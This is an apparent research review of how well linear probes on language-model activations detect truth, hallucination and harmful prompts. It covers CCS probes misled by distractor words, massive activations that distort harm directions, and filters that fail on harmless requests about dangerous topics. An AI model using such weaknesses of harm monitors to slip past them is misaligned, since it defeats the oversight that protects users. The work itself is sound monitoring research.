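Extra examples don't help if the label is an XOR that has no linear direction in the model. A probe whose predictions reverse on new data may have failed because that direction is missing or because its training data were too narrow. The reversal doesn't show which, because separate probes for each value of b point in opposite directions in both cases, as they did for country in the BlueDot network. A researcher can find out by fitting one probe on all four combinations of the two features. If it does well on held-out examples, the direction exists and the original training data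 were too narrow. If it can't beat 75% accuracy, the direction is probably missing.

### Why regularisation favours the single feature

A toy model suggests another reason why probes learn a instead of a XOR b. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on the Universal-AND problem, which is to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The main version had 100 binary inputs, three active at a time, and 1,000 ReLU units. The inputs form 4,950 pairs, so each unit has to contribute to many of them.

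In the trained network, each connection from an input to a unit had one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the units therefore fall into four groups. The table shows each group's output if we give every unit an offset of 0.05 and ignore the other inputs.

| v₁ | v₂ | A: weights 0.1, 0.1 | B1: weights 0.1, −0.25 | B2: weights −0.25, 0.1 | C: weights −0.25, −0.25 |
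|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so some weighted sum of them gives any label we like. A network trained only to compute AND therefore makes XOR readable too. The weights are:

| Label | A | B1 | B2 | C | Length of the weight vector |
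|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ AND v₂ | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 8.00 |
| v₁ alone | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 | 6.80 |
| v₁ XOR v₂ | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 | 16.33 |

(The paper's printed formula for v₁ has B1 and B2 the wrong way round, which doesn't affect the length.) The lengths for v₁ and the XOR are

√(16 + 64/9 + 16 + 64/9) = √46.2 ≈ 6.80

√(400/9 + 400/9 + 1600/9) = √266.7 ≈ 16.33

so the XOR weights are 2.4 times as long. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and the XOR readout incurs 5.8 times as large a penalty. If v₂ is always 0 in training, both readouts fit the data equally well, and the penalty favours v₁.

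A real probe isn't limited to these two choices, but it still classifies correctly. Without an offset, the shortest weight vector that gives the correct outputs when v₂ = 0 has weights of 10/3 for A and B1 and −10/3 for B2 and C. When v₂ = 1, this probe outputs 0 if v₁ is absent and 0.83 if it is present, so a cut-off at 0.5 still separates the two cases.

The ratio is 2.4 if the four groups are equal in size. Newgas found that about three quarters of the connections had the positive weight, which makes group C the smallest, with a sixteenth of the units. With these group sizes, spreading the readout over individual units raises the ratio to about 3.5. Penalizing the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares could reverse the preference in some versions of the network.

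The toy model explains how XOR can be readable without misleading most probes, but it is much cleaner than a language model. The toy model worked almost as well with random first-layer weights, whereas shuffling the weights of LLaMA-2-13B made the XOR unreadable. This difference may be because only three inputs are active at once in the toy model, so other features add little noise.

### Unsupervised truth probes

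Marks ran the experiments because of a dispute about probes trained without labels. A method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to find what a language model takes to be true by comparing two versions of each question, one with each possible answer. For example, x⁺ might be a film review followed by a claim that its sentiment is positive, and x⁻ the same review with a claim that it is negative. CCS fits a linear probe followed by a sigmoid, with output p, to minimise

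[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term of the CCS loss is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. CCS was designed in the hope that few features besides truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the question can satisfy both terms of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss. For example, let h be 1 if a review mentions a dog and 0 if it doesn't, and let x⁺ and x⁻ be the review with each of the two possible answers attached. If p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, both terms are exactly zero. This probe computes an XOR of h and the attached answer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can do so on real activations.

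Their experiments suggest that it can. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt and read the activations of Chinchilla-70B at layer 30 of 80. Unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. Principal component analysis and clustering sorted the prompts by the random word instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

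Marks doubted that a linear probe could learn the random word in this way. CCS first subtracts the average activation for each answer, which removes the direction that distinguishes "positive" from "negative". One of the paper's co-authors replied that the XOR of the answer and the random word would have its own direction, which the subtraction would leave in place.

We can check this reply with a simple model of the activations. Let e be +1 or −1 for the attached answer, d for the random word and s for the review's true sentiment. Suppose the activation is

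e·u + d·v + s·z + (e × d)·w + (e × s)·t

where u, v, z, w and t are directions with some length. The product e × s is +1 when the attached answer is correct, so t is the truth direction. The product e × d is the XOR of the answer and the distracting word, with the sign reversed, so w is the distractor direction. Subtracting x⁻ from x⁺ gives

2u + 2d·w + 2s·t

The normalisation then removes 2u. The remainder varies along w with the random word and along t with the sentiment, so an unsupervised method will tend to find the random word if w is much longer than t. A supervised probe avoids this because its labels identify s.

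Marks's experiments supported the co-author by showing that such XOR directions exist, though in LLaMA-2-13B rather than Chinchilla. The practical objection to CCS still stands, since the method cannot select t over w.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a remedy, which is to group the question pairs by their average activation and normalise each group separately. In the model above, the average of a pair is d·v + s·z, so a strong distractor splits the pairs into a "Banana" group and a "Shed" group. Within each group d is constant, and subtracting the group's average removes w and leaves t. If the pairs grouped by sentiment instead, the same step would erase the truth signal, so the remedy relies on the distractor being more prominent than the answer in the pair averages.

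### Truth and negation across the layers

The most complete evidence of a reversed probe comes from statements with and without "not". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted truth probes on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new plain statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds.

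*Truth is Universal* (2024) had already traced this kind of failure to two directions. A general truth direction points from false to true for all statements, while a polarity-sensitive direction points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to tell the two directions apart, since they differ only on negated statements.

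Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained:

| Layer | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.1 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| Middle layers | larger | smaller |

These shares correspond to A² and K² in the calculation above. The formula therefore predicts a reversal at layer 7, chance performance around layer 12 and good transfer in later layers, which roughly matches the measured AUROCs. The general direction is present but weak at layer 7, so a probe trained on both kinds of statement might already work there.

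For statements about cities, the polarity-sensitive direction is the association axis, which represents whether the city is in the country named. The early-layer probe has therefore found one of the features that determine whether a statement is true, while truth itself becomes prominent only in later layers.

Poulis and colleagues also tested probes on arithmetic and on statements such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany". These probes performed best at much later layers than probes for single facts, and their directions were less stable from layer to layer. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions, and could make probes transfer better between factual tasks. Whether a label is linearly readable may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the layer.

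### A harm label built from two features

If harm depends on an XOR, as in the invented requests about fires and smoke alarms, the evidence from language models gives some reason to expect a harm direction in the middle or later layers. LLaMA-2-13B had directions even for XORs with no apparent use, and distinguishing "disable a smoke alarm" from "put out a fire" is useful for a chat model. The harmful requests would differ from both benign groups along such a direction, so a linear probe trained on all four combinations could detect them.

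But a model does not necessarily have a linear XOR direction for a particular label. Disc colour, an XOR of ownership and turn, never became linear in the Othello model. The attempted replication with Amazon reviews also found no usable XOR direction at any layer. Even where a direction exists, it may be weak in early layers or at the token that the probe reads.

The XOR experiments are also less informative about three groups in a row. Marks combined pairs of yes-or-no features, but harmful requests can lie between two benign groups along a single graded feature. A linear probe can then separate the classes only if the model moves the harmful group off the line between the benign ones, and none of these experiments tested whether language models do this.

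## Harmful and benign prompts measured layer by layer

None of the studies discussed below shows harmful prompts lying between two groups of benign ones in a language model's representations. The closest evidence is that linear scores perform worse in the middle layers of one small model, but that drop has at least one other explanation.

### Average scores at every layer

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, fitted a harm direction at every layer of four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They applied Fisher's linear discriminant to last-token activations, then scored each prompt by the cosine between its activation and the direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores of harmful prompts stayed close to zero up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers and reached at least 0.4 near the end. Benign prompts averaged close to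 zero, with no steady rise. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Harmful prompts have the highest average in these trajectories, but benign prompts could still form two groups, one on either side of them. If benign prompts were split evenly between −0.8 and +0.8, their average would also be zero, and harmful prompts at 0.4 would lie between the two groups.

The stability of the directions is better evidence that the class means differ. When two classes have equal means, as in the running example, directions fitted on separate halves of the data are almost unrelated. Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted each direction on five random splits and found cosines above 0.97 at every layer of every model. If the splits shared prompts, some of that agreement is automatic, but cosines this high would be unlikely if the means were equal. So the case where a linear probe learns nothing did not occur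 at the last token of these models. There could still be a small benign group beyond the harmful prompts, because it would hardly change the means.

Part of the difference between harmful and benign prompts may have little to do with harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt computed seven summary numbers from each prompt's scores at all layers, such as the final score and the layer where the score first became high, and gave them to a small network. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, was 86.3 out of 100 on Llama. The F1 score was still 77.2 when they replaced the fitted directions with random ones.

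### A dip in the middle layers of Qwen2.5

Llorente-Saguer's April 2026 paper covers 12 smaller models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They come from four families, each with a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" model, which has had its weights edited to remove its ability to refuse.

The direction tuned for ranking had an average AUROC of 0.982 across models, using the best layer of each. In Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, the choice of layer hardly matters, because linear scores have an AUROC above 0.92 from the early layers onwards. In all three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers, both the difference-of-means direction and the tuned direction fall below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20. They recover by layer 22, where the tuned direction reaches 0.988 in the chat model.

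A score based on angles has no such dip. It also uses a direction w fitted on both classes, but it ranks each activation x by its angle from that direction:

arccos(x·w / ‖x‖)

where w has length one. This score stays above 0.95 throughout layers 2 to 20. The arccosine falls steadily as its argument rises, so ranking by angle is the same as ranking by x·w/‖x‖ in reverse order. The angle score is therefore just a linear score computed after dividing the activation by its length.

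We would expect a linear score to fail before the division and work after it for some flanked classes, as in the layer normalisation example. If the groups were well separated, an AUROC below 0.80 would mean that more than a fifth of the benign prompts scored above the harmful ones.

Llorente-Saguer plots the scores of both classes only at the layer chosen for detection, so the plots can't show whether the benign prompts form two groups inside the dip. At layer 22 of the Qwen2.5 chat model, the highest benign scores along the difference-of-means direction overlap the harmful scores. This looks like ordinary imperfect separation rather than a second benign group above the harmful prompts.

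Hard-benign prompts didn't lie beyond the harmful ones at the chosen layers either. Averaged over the 12 models, the tuned direction caught 60% of HarmBench's harmful requests when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, and 77% when it allowed them on 1% of XSTest prompts. The highest-scoring benign prompts were thus mostly ordinary instructions. The XSTest figure is less certain because its threshold depends on only two or three of 250 prompts.

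### Two explanations for the dip

One explanation is that max-pooled benign activations in Qwen2.5 form groups on both sides of the harmful ones. If all activations also shared a large constant component, dividing each one by its length would separate the classes.

Dividing by length works only if the benign groups are far apart. It hardly helped in the running example, where they are three standard deviations from the harmful group. Reaching an AUROC of 0.95 there would require a distance of just over ten standard deviations. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions than the example's, so a smaller distance might be enough.

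The second explanation involves "massive activations" rather than flanking. These are huge values that transformers often produce on a few coordinates at a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that these values can be several orders of magnitude larger than typical ones. One or two early steps of the network add them to the residual stream, and a few late steps cancel them. In between, they account for most of the residual vector's length.

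The dip in Qwen2.5-0.5B has a similar shape. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the huge values appear in layers 4 and 5 of 28 and disappear in the last two. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier found them in layers 2 to 30 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B they occur on the first token for a wide range of inputs. With Llorente-Saguer's max-pooling, a huge positive value on the first token would enter the pooled vector of every prompt.

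A value that was identical in every prompt would do no harm, because it would cancel in the difference of means. But a coordinate that averages 1,000 and varies by only 1% has a standard deviation of 10, and we can work out what this does to a probe:

1. Suppose harmful and benign prompts differ by 4 units on one axis, with noise of 1 unit. On its own, this axis gives an AUROC of 0.998.
2. The huge coordinate has the same distribution in both classes. With 100 examples of each class, the sample means still typically differ on it by about 1.4.
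3. The difference-of-means direction therefore has weights in the ratio 4 to 1.4.
4. On new prompts, the harm axis separates the class averages by 4 × 4 = 16. The combined noise is √(4² + 14²) ≈ 15.
5. The AUROC falls to about 0.78.

Dividing each activation by its length makes the huge coordinate almost exactly 1 for every prompt, which removes its variation. The coordinate along the harm axis shrinks by nearly the same factor in every prompt, so the AUROC returns to about 0.998.

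The tuned direction could fail for the same reason. Its fitting method starts from the difference of means and passes the score difference for each harmful-benign pair through a sigmoid. If two scores differ by 20, the sigmoid's slope is about two billionths, so that pair has almost no influence. The sigmoid therefore makes the method depend on the overall scale of the activations, although Llorente-Saguer states that it doesn't. With large enough activations, the optimiser could stop close to the difference of means.

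Massive activations can't fully explain the dip, because they also occur in models without one. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found them in Gemma-3-1B, though they were much smaller without the special token that marks the start of a text. The details of pooling could explain why model families differ. Taking the maximum keeps a huge positive value but discards a huge negative one. Llorente-Saguer also pooled over "content tokens", which may exclude the start token.

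The published figures are consistent with both explanations, since both predict that linear scores fail and the angle score works. The April paper gives no activation lengths and no score plots for the layers in the dip. Fisher's linear discriminant would be a good test, because it should correct for a huge coordinate but can't separate the classes if their means are equal. Leaving the first token out of the pool would be another test.

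Other results in the April paper make flanking less likely, at least at the last token. On last-token activations from the Qwen2.5 chat model, the tuned direction had an AUROC of 0.977 at layer 14 with plain prompts, and 0.991 at layer 12 with prompts in chat format. Both layers are inside the dip. Symmetric flanking would have put both figures near 0.5, so if flanking exists in this model, pooling probably creates it.

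The dip itself is uncertain because the paper reports two conflicting values for the same measurement. At layer 12, the tuned direction's AUROC on max-pooled activations from plain prompts is below 0.80 in the layer-by-layer results, but Llorente-Saguer reports 0.968 in a separate experiment on the same model. The paper doesn't reconcile the two. If the higher figure is right, the harmful prompts can't lie symmetrically between two benign groups at that layer.

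### Opposite placement in two model families

A detector that flags deviations in both directions might seem to be evidence of flanking, since it exists to handle harmful prompts on either side of benign ones. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, described one in March that needs no harmful examples for fitting. It starts from the last-token activations of 200 Alpaca prompts and finds their first principal component c. Each new prompt then has an angle from c:

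θ(x) = arccos(x·c / ‖x‖)

The detector fits a normal distribution to the angles of the 200 benign prompts, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Its score is the negative log-likelihood:

s(x) = (θ(x) − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²) + constant

Squaring makes the score depend only on how far the angle is from the benign average. Across six versions of two small Qwen models, this score separated AdvBench's harmful prompts from new Alpaca prompts with an AUROC of 0.937 to 0.964. It also perfectly separated the harmful prompts from XSTest's hard-benign prompts.

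The average angles, converted to degrees, show where each group lies:

| Model | Hard-benign | Ordinary benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 63° | 67° | 104° |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 63° | 67° | 103° |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, abliterated | 63° | 67° | 103° |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 104° | 104° | 78° |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat | 102° | 101° | 75° |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, abliterated | 112° | 109° | 75° |

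Harmful prompts have the largest average angle in every Qwen3.5 model and the smallest in every Qwen2.5 model. In all six models, ordinary and hard-benign prompts are therefore on the same side of the harmful ones, not on opposite sides as flanking would require.

The reversal between families may not reflect a real difference. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because c and −c describe the same axis. Replacing c with −c changes every angle θ to 180° − θ. For the Qwen2.5 base model, this would put both benign groups at 76° and harmful prompts at 102°, the same order as in Qwen3.5. Llorente-Saguer regards the cause of the reversal as an open question and does not describe a rule for choosing the sign. The choice of sign does not affect the detector's score.

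These averages don't rule out a small group of benign prompts beyond the harmful ones. An AUROC of 0.937 to 0.964 means that a random benign prompt deviates more than a random harmful one 4% to 6% of the time. In the Qwen3.5 base model, a benign prompt that deviates that much could have an angle above 104° or below about 30°, and the published figures don't show how many are on each side.

Such a group is rare, but it makes a filter less accurate. Based on the precision figures in the March paper, a filter that caught 90% of the harmful prompts would also have flagged 7% to 13% of the ordinary ones.

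The March paper also compares the detector with a simpler score, the straight-line distance from the benign average. Llorente-Saguer notes that this score changes sign across layers, which suggests that harmful prompts are sometimes nearer to the benign average than benign prompts are. That would happen if the harmful prompts lay between two benign groups, but also if they were very similar to each other. In high dimensions, the members of a widely scattered class are far from their own average, so a compact group can be nearer to that average even if it is off to one side.

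### The full stop at the end of a prompt

The harmful prompts in the March experiment were very similar to each other. Their angles had a standard deviation of 2° to 3°, compared with 10° to 16° for ordinary benign prompts. Llorente-Saguer suspects that AdvBench's repetitive phrasing is the cause.

Final punctuation, which Llorente-Saguer removed from the prompts in the April experiments, could have the same effect more directly. According to the April paper, every AdvBench prompt originally ended in punctuation, compared with 0.1% of Alpaca prompts and no XSTest prompts. The XSTest figure is odd because most of its prompts are questions, so these counts should be checked against the original datasets. But the argument depends only on a consistent difference between the sources.

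The March paper doesn't mention removing punctuation, and its detector uses the activation at the last token. If every harmful prompt ended in a full stop, the detector compared full stops with ordinary words. Activations at full stops are likely to resemble each other more than activations at many different words, which could explain both the compact harmful group and the perfect separation from XSTest.

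A benign-only score, the angle from the average benign activation, did much worse in April. Its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.77 and averaged 0.61 over the 12 models, no better than the 0.64 for a single random direction in each model. It caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate in every model.

We can't attribute the whole drop to punctuation, because the April test changed several other things. It pooled over all tokens, used the average activation instead of the principal component, flagged deviations in only one direction and added two new sources of harmful prompts. It also counted XSTest as benign, although the score against XSTest alone still exceeded 0.95 in two Qwen3.5 models. Rerunning the March detector without final punctuation would show how much of its result depends on that punctuation.

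Directions fitted on both classes have less of this weakness. On last-token activations without final punctuation, the tuned direction still averaged an AUROC of 0.972 across the four chat models. That rules out punctuation as the main source of its success, but not other differences between the datasets, such as topic, vocabulary or sentence form.

### Different kinds of harm

"Harmful" is a broad label, and a model could represent different kinds of harm in different places. One group of researchers examined this in Olmo 3 7B, an open model released with checkpoints (copies saved during training). They collected 1,000 prompts for each of seven kinds of harm. At layer 15, they computed the difference between the mean activation for each kind and the mean activation for ordinary Alpaca prompts.

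The seven directions were related but remained distinct, even in the final chat model. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs formed a fairly tight cluster. The directions for discrimination and hate speech were further from it, and the one for privacy violations was the furthest.

A linear probe can work even when harmful prompts form several groups. Let v₁ to v₇ be the shifts from the benign average to the average of each kind of harm, and let w be the general harm direction. If w·vₖ is positive for every k, all seven harmful averages are on the same side of the benign one, and a probe along w can at least partly detect each kind. If two kinds of harm lay in opposite directions from the benign prompts, the benign class would be in the middle. The general direction in Olmo is an average over all seven kinds, and the researchers describe a component that the kinds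 share, which makes this arrangement unlikely for these categories.

Some kinds of harm also become detectable at later layers than others. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that scores for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, typically became high around layer 7. Scores for social stereotypes became high around layer 19 and rose less steadily. At layer 10, a probe might therefore score jailbreaks well above benign prompts but stereotypes among them. A researcher who pooled the two kinds would see harmful prompts spread across the benign ones. Splitting the results by kind of harm would distinguish this from a case where harmful prompts lie between two benign groups.

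### Harmfulness and refusal

A chat model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and it can refuse a harmless one. According to Llorente-Saguer, Zhao and colleagues changed the activations of three chat models along a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), and found different effects on behaviour. The harmfulness and refusal signals also appeared at different token positions.

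Llorente-Saguer's experiments fit this account. Harm detection in the abliterated models, which can no longer refuse, was within 0.003 AUROC of that in the chat models. For a more direct test, Llorente-Saguer removed from the activations the difference-of-means direction at the last token of the chat format, which other researchers had used to identify refusal. This changed the AUROC by at most 0.02 when the probe read max-pooled activations, but lowered it from about 0.99 to between 0.60 and 0.81 when the probe read the last token.

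Removing the difference of means makes the two class averages equal on the training data, whatever the geometry. Linear methods should then do badly, as the *LEACE* result shows for convex losses. Llorente-Saguer interprets a large fall of this kind as evidence that the harm signal at one position is concentrated along a single direction, but the unchanged performance on pooled activations is more informative, because the procedure does not guarantee it.

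A probe may detect the refusal signal when its user wants the harm signal, and this could lead to flanking. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary requests produce no refusal signal, jailbreaks produce a weak one, and harmless requests with alarming wording produce a strong one. The jailbreaks would then lie between two benign groups on the refusal axis. A separate harm axis could still distinguish them from both groups, but a probe fitted only on plain requests that the model refuses might not use it.

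Further training can also change the direction a probe needs. Llorente-Saguer fitted a difference-of-means direction on the base version of Gemma-3 and applied it to the chat version. Its AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the chat model's own direction, but it caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75.1%. A high AUROC with a low catch rate can indicate that a small group of benign prompts scores higher than the harmful ones. Here, the simpler explanation is that the two directions were 73° apart.

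### High scores before the model has learned anything

The Olmo researchers also measured how well their directions worked at 39 checkpoints, from the start of training to the final chat model. On new prompts from the same sources, the AUROC was already very high near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing, probably because harmful and benign prompts contain different words. Even a network with random weights gives different words different activations, and a linear probe needs only a few distinctive words to separate the two sources.

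To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words without changing their meaning. For some kinds of harm, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy violations it stayed near the maximum, so rewriting hadn't removed every superficial difference.

A stricter test paired each harmful prompt with a benign version that kept its sentence structure but replaced the harmful content. On these pairs, the directions performed near chance at the start of training and improved as training went on. When the benign prompts also had new phrasing and sentence structure, scores at early checkpoints were high again, because a sentence's form now predicted its label.

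The researchers found a similar result when they added each direction to the final chat model's activations and counted refusals. Directions from the earliest checkpoints either made the output incoherent or had no reliable effect. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards changed the refusal rate predictably, although much less than those from the chat model itself. A direction can therefore separate two prompt sets almost perfectly even if the model doesn't use it.

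High AUROCs on public prompt sets are therefore weak evidence against flanking. Suppose that harmful prompts lie between two benign groups on every axis that represents meaning, but the harmful and benign datasets also differ by 4 standard deviations on an axis for sentence form. A difference-of-means probe would use that axis and have an AUROC of 0.998. A plot of its scores would show two well-separated classes at every layer where the axis exists. The flanked arrangement would appear only in a test on harmful and harmless requests matched for sentence form.

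## Linear and nonlinear readouts compared on language models

If harmful prompts lay between two benign groups in a language model, and no other direction separated them, a nonlinear readout would do far better than a linear one on the same activations. The gap in AUROC was about 0.47 in the running example and 0.50 for the country feature in the BlueDot network. The gaps in the comparisons below are all much smaller.

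The AUROC gap between the linear and nonlinear readouts also limits how large a second benign group could be. If a fraction f of the benign examples formed a well-separated group beyond the harmful ones, the AUROC of a linear score along the axis through the groups would fall by f, while a readout that found both benign groups would lose nothing. With a gap of 0.002, the second group could therefore contain at most 0.2% of the benign examples.

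This reasoning works only if the data include the second benign group and the nonlinear readout has enough examples to learn to separate it from the harmful ones. Otherwise both readouts misclassify that group, and the gap between them is small even though the harmful examples lie between two benign groups.

### Hallucinated and factual answers

The cleanest comparison is on hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) fitted logistic regression and a network with 256 ReLU units to the same activations, taken from the last token of texts already labelled as factual or hallucinated. They used the best layer for each model and dataset. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

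| Dataset | Examples | Logistic regression | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 4,135 | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue | 20,000 | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| FaithDial | 5,848 | 0.954 | 0.953 |

The two readouts differed by at most 0.002 in each of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The network did better in three, all on TruthfulQA, and worse in five.

The network probably had enough data to detect a harmful class lying between two benign groups. On the smallest dataset, each fit used about 3,300 examples with roughly 4,000 coordinates each. If the outer groups were three standard deviations from the centre, n·s⁴ in the XOR theorem would be about 65 times σ⁴·d. This is a wide margin, although the theorem is only a guide here.

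When Lee and colleagues removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations, the AUROC of logistic regression fell to 0.499. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with the refusal direction, a linear probe should fail after such an edit whatever the geometry. Fitting the small network to the edited activations would be a better test, because the network could still detect harmful examples that lie between two benign groups.

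The shapes of the classes suggest that a class could contain separate groups. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is 0 for a normal distribution and −1.2 for a uniform one. Lee and colleagues found values as low as −1.1, so at least one class may have a flat or two-humped distribution. The two benign groups in the running example have a value of −1.6. Even if a class has two humps, the other class can't lie between them to any useful extent, or the network would have outperformed the linear probe.

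These results apply to texts supplied by a dataset, not to answers a model writes itself. In a pilot with 817 examples, a direction fitted on supplied texts had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers. Lee and colleagues also cite Liang and Wang (2025), in which small networks did beat linear probes at detecting hallucinations token by token in freely generated text.

### Small gains and their baselines

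*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) includes a broader test covering 17 concepts, among them toxicity, academic tone and hedging. The paper mainly compares ways of combining a passage's token activations into one vector. As a preliminary check, Agarwal fitted a linear probe and a two-layer network to averaged activations from three models, using about 700 positive and 700 negative training passages for most concepts. Agarwal flagged a concept as nonlinear if the network's AUROC was at least 0.03 higher than the probe's.

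Both readouts did poorly on five concepts: causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and negation. The network did worse than the linear probe on all five, by 0.008 to 0.18. If the linear probe had failed because a concept's examples lay between two groups of other examples, the network should have done better.

However, the scores for these concepts are suspiciously low. In the main tests, four of the five had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.41, which is below chance. Agarwal's method of making the negative passages could explain this. For all five concepts, each negative is a positive passage with the relevant words removed or replaced, so most passages have a near-copy with the opposite label. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that memorises the passage's subject will get the second copy wrong. A network can memorise more than a linear probe,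 so it would do even worse. The results for these five hard concepts are therefore weak evidence about geometry in either direction.

Agarwal flagged six concepts as nonlinear in Llama and Gemma. The paper also lists two of them, legal formality and negation, among the concepts where the network did worse, so it contradicts itself there. Linear scores for the other four (toxicity, frustration, deference and the sentiment of film reviews) averaged between 0.70 and 0.90, so the linear probe was far from failing.

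Toxicity is the closest of the four to harm. If its gain of 0.03 came entirely from a second, well-separated group of harmless passages, that group would contain about 3% of all the harmless passages. But many other curved boundaries would produce the same gain, and 0.03 is close to the uncertainty of about 0.028 that Agarwal gives for a single test fold.

A gain of this size can also come from fitting the linear probe badly. Lee and colleagues compared a small network with two versions of logistic regression on chat models, again at the best layer:

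| Readout | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, weak penalty on large weights | 0.935 |
| Small network | 0.950 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | 0.957 |

The network scores 0.015 higher than the first version of the linear probe, which makes nonlinearity appear to help, but 0.007 lower than the second. The choice of penalty changed the linear score by 0.022, more than either of these differences. A reported gain from a nonlinear readout is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher has also tuned the linear one.

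### Harmless requests on the same topics

A harm filter must also handle harmless requests about dangerous topics, and broad training sets often lack such requests. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. One request might ask for help deploying malware without permission, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every one. The main set has 70 pairs.

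In each of five models, Schwarz fitted a difference-of-means direction on 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca instructions. These directions separated new AdvBench prompts from XSTest's harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999. On the 70 pairs, the AUROC fell to 0.701 to 0.860.

Schwarz then fitted three other readouts to the same 200 training activations: logistic regression, a classifier with a Gaussian kernel, and a network with one hidden layer. The cut-off for each readout was the score that 95% of another 100 AdvBench prompts exceeded. The table shows the range over the five models on the 70 pairs.

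| Readout | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Logistic regression | 0.799–0.893 | 43–67% | 1–7% |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.726–0.803 | 20–57% | 1–21% |
| Small network | 0.778–0.876 | 29–53% | 0–6% |

The last three readouts blocked far fewer harmless requests but missed many more harmful ones. Much of this difference comes from where the cut-offs fell. When Schwarz chose each cut-off on some of the pairs and tested it on others, the balanced accuracy was 67–77% for difference of means, 70–84% for logistic regression, 62–77% for the kernel and 64–82% for the network.

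The nonlinear readouts did not rank examples better either. Logistic regression had the highest AUROC in all five models, and the Gaussian kernel did worse than even the difference of means in three.

This is weaker evidence against flanking than it might seem, because the training data contained few or no harmless requests on dangerous topics. In the running example, suppose a researcher trains only on the benign group at −3 and the harmful group at 0. Those examples don't show that the group at +3 is benign. A linear probe will give that group its highest harm scores, and a nonlinear readout could give it almost any score. Nonlinear readouts can only separate a harmful class in the middle if they are trained on benign examples from both sides.

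### Training on the matched pairs

To see what training on the right examples would change, Schwarz trained logistic regression, a Gaussian kernel and a small network on some of the pairs and tested them on others. The readouts used the last token of the request in three of the models. All nine combinations of model and readout had an AUROC between 0.980 and 0.995. On two further sets of 120 and 217 pairs, the same readouts still had an AUROC between 0.930 and 0.982.

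Once the training set contained matched pairs, a linear probe could separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic. The lack of such pairs was therefore at least as much of a problem as the shape of the boundary. The high linear scores also rule out a symmetric arrangement in which the harmful requests lie between two groups of harmless requests on the same topic.

However, the harmful requests could still lie between the same-topic harmless requests and ordinary benign prompts. Training on the pairs alone doesn't test this, because it leaves out the ordinary prompts.

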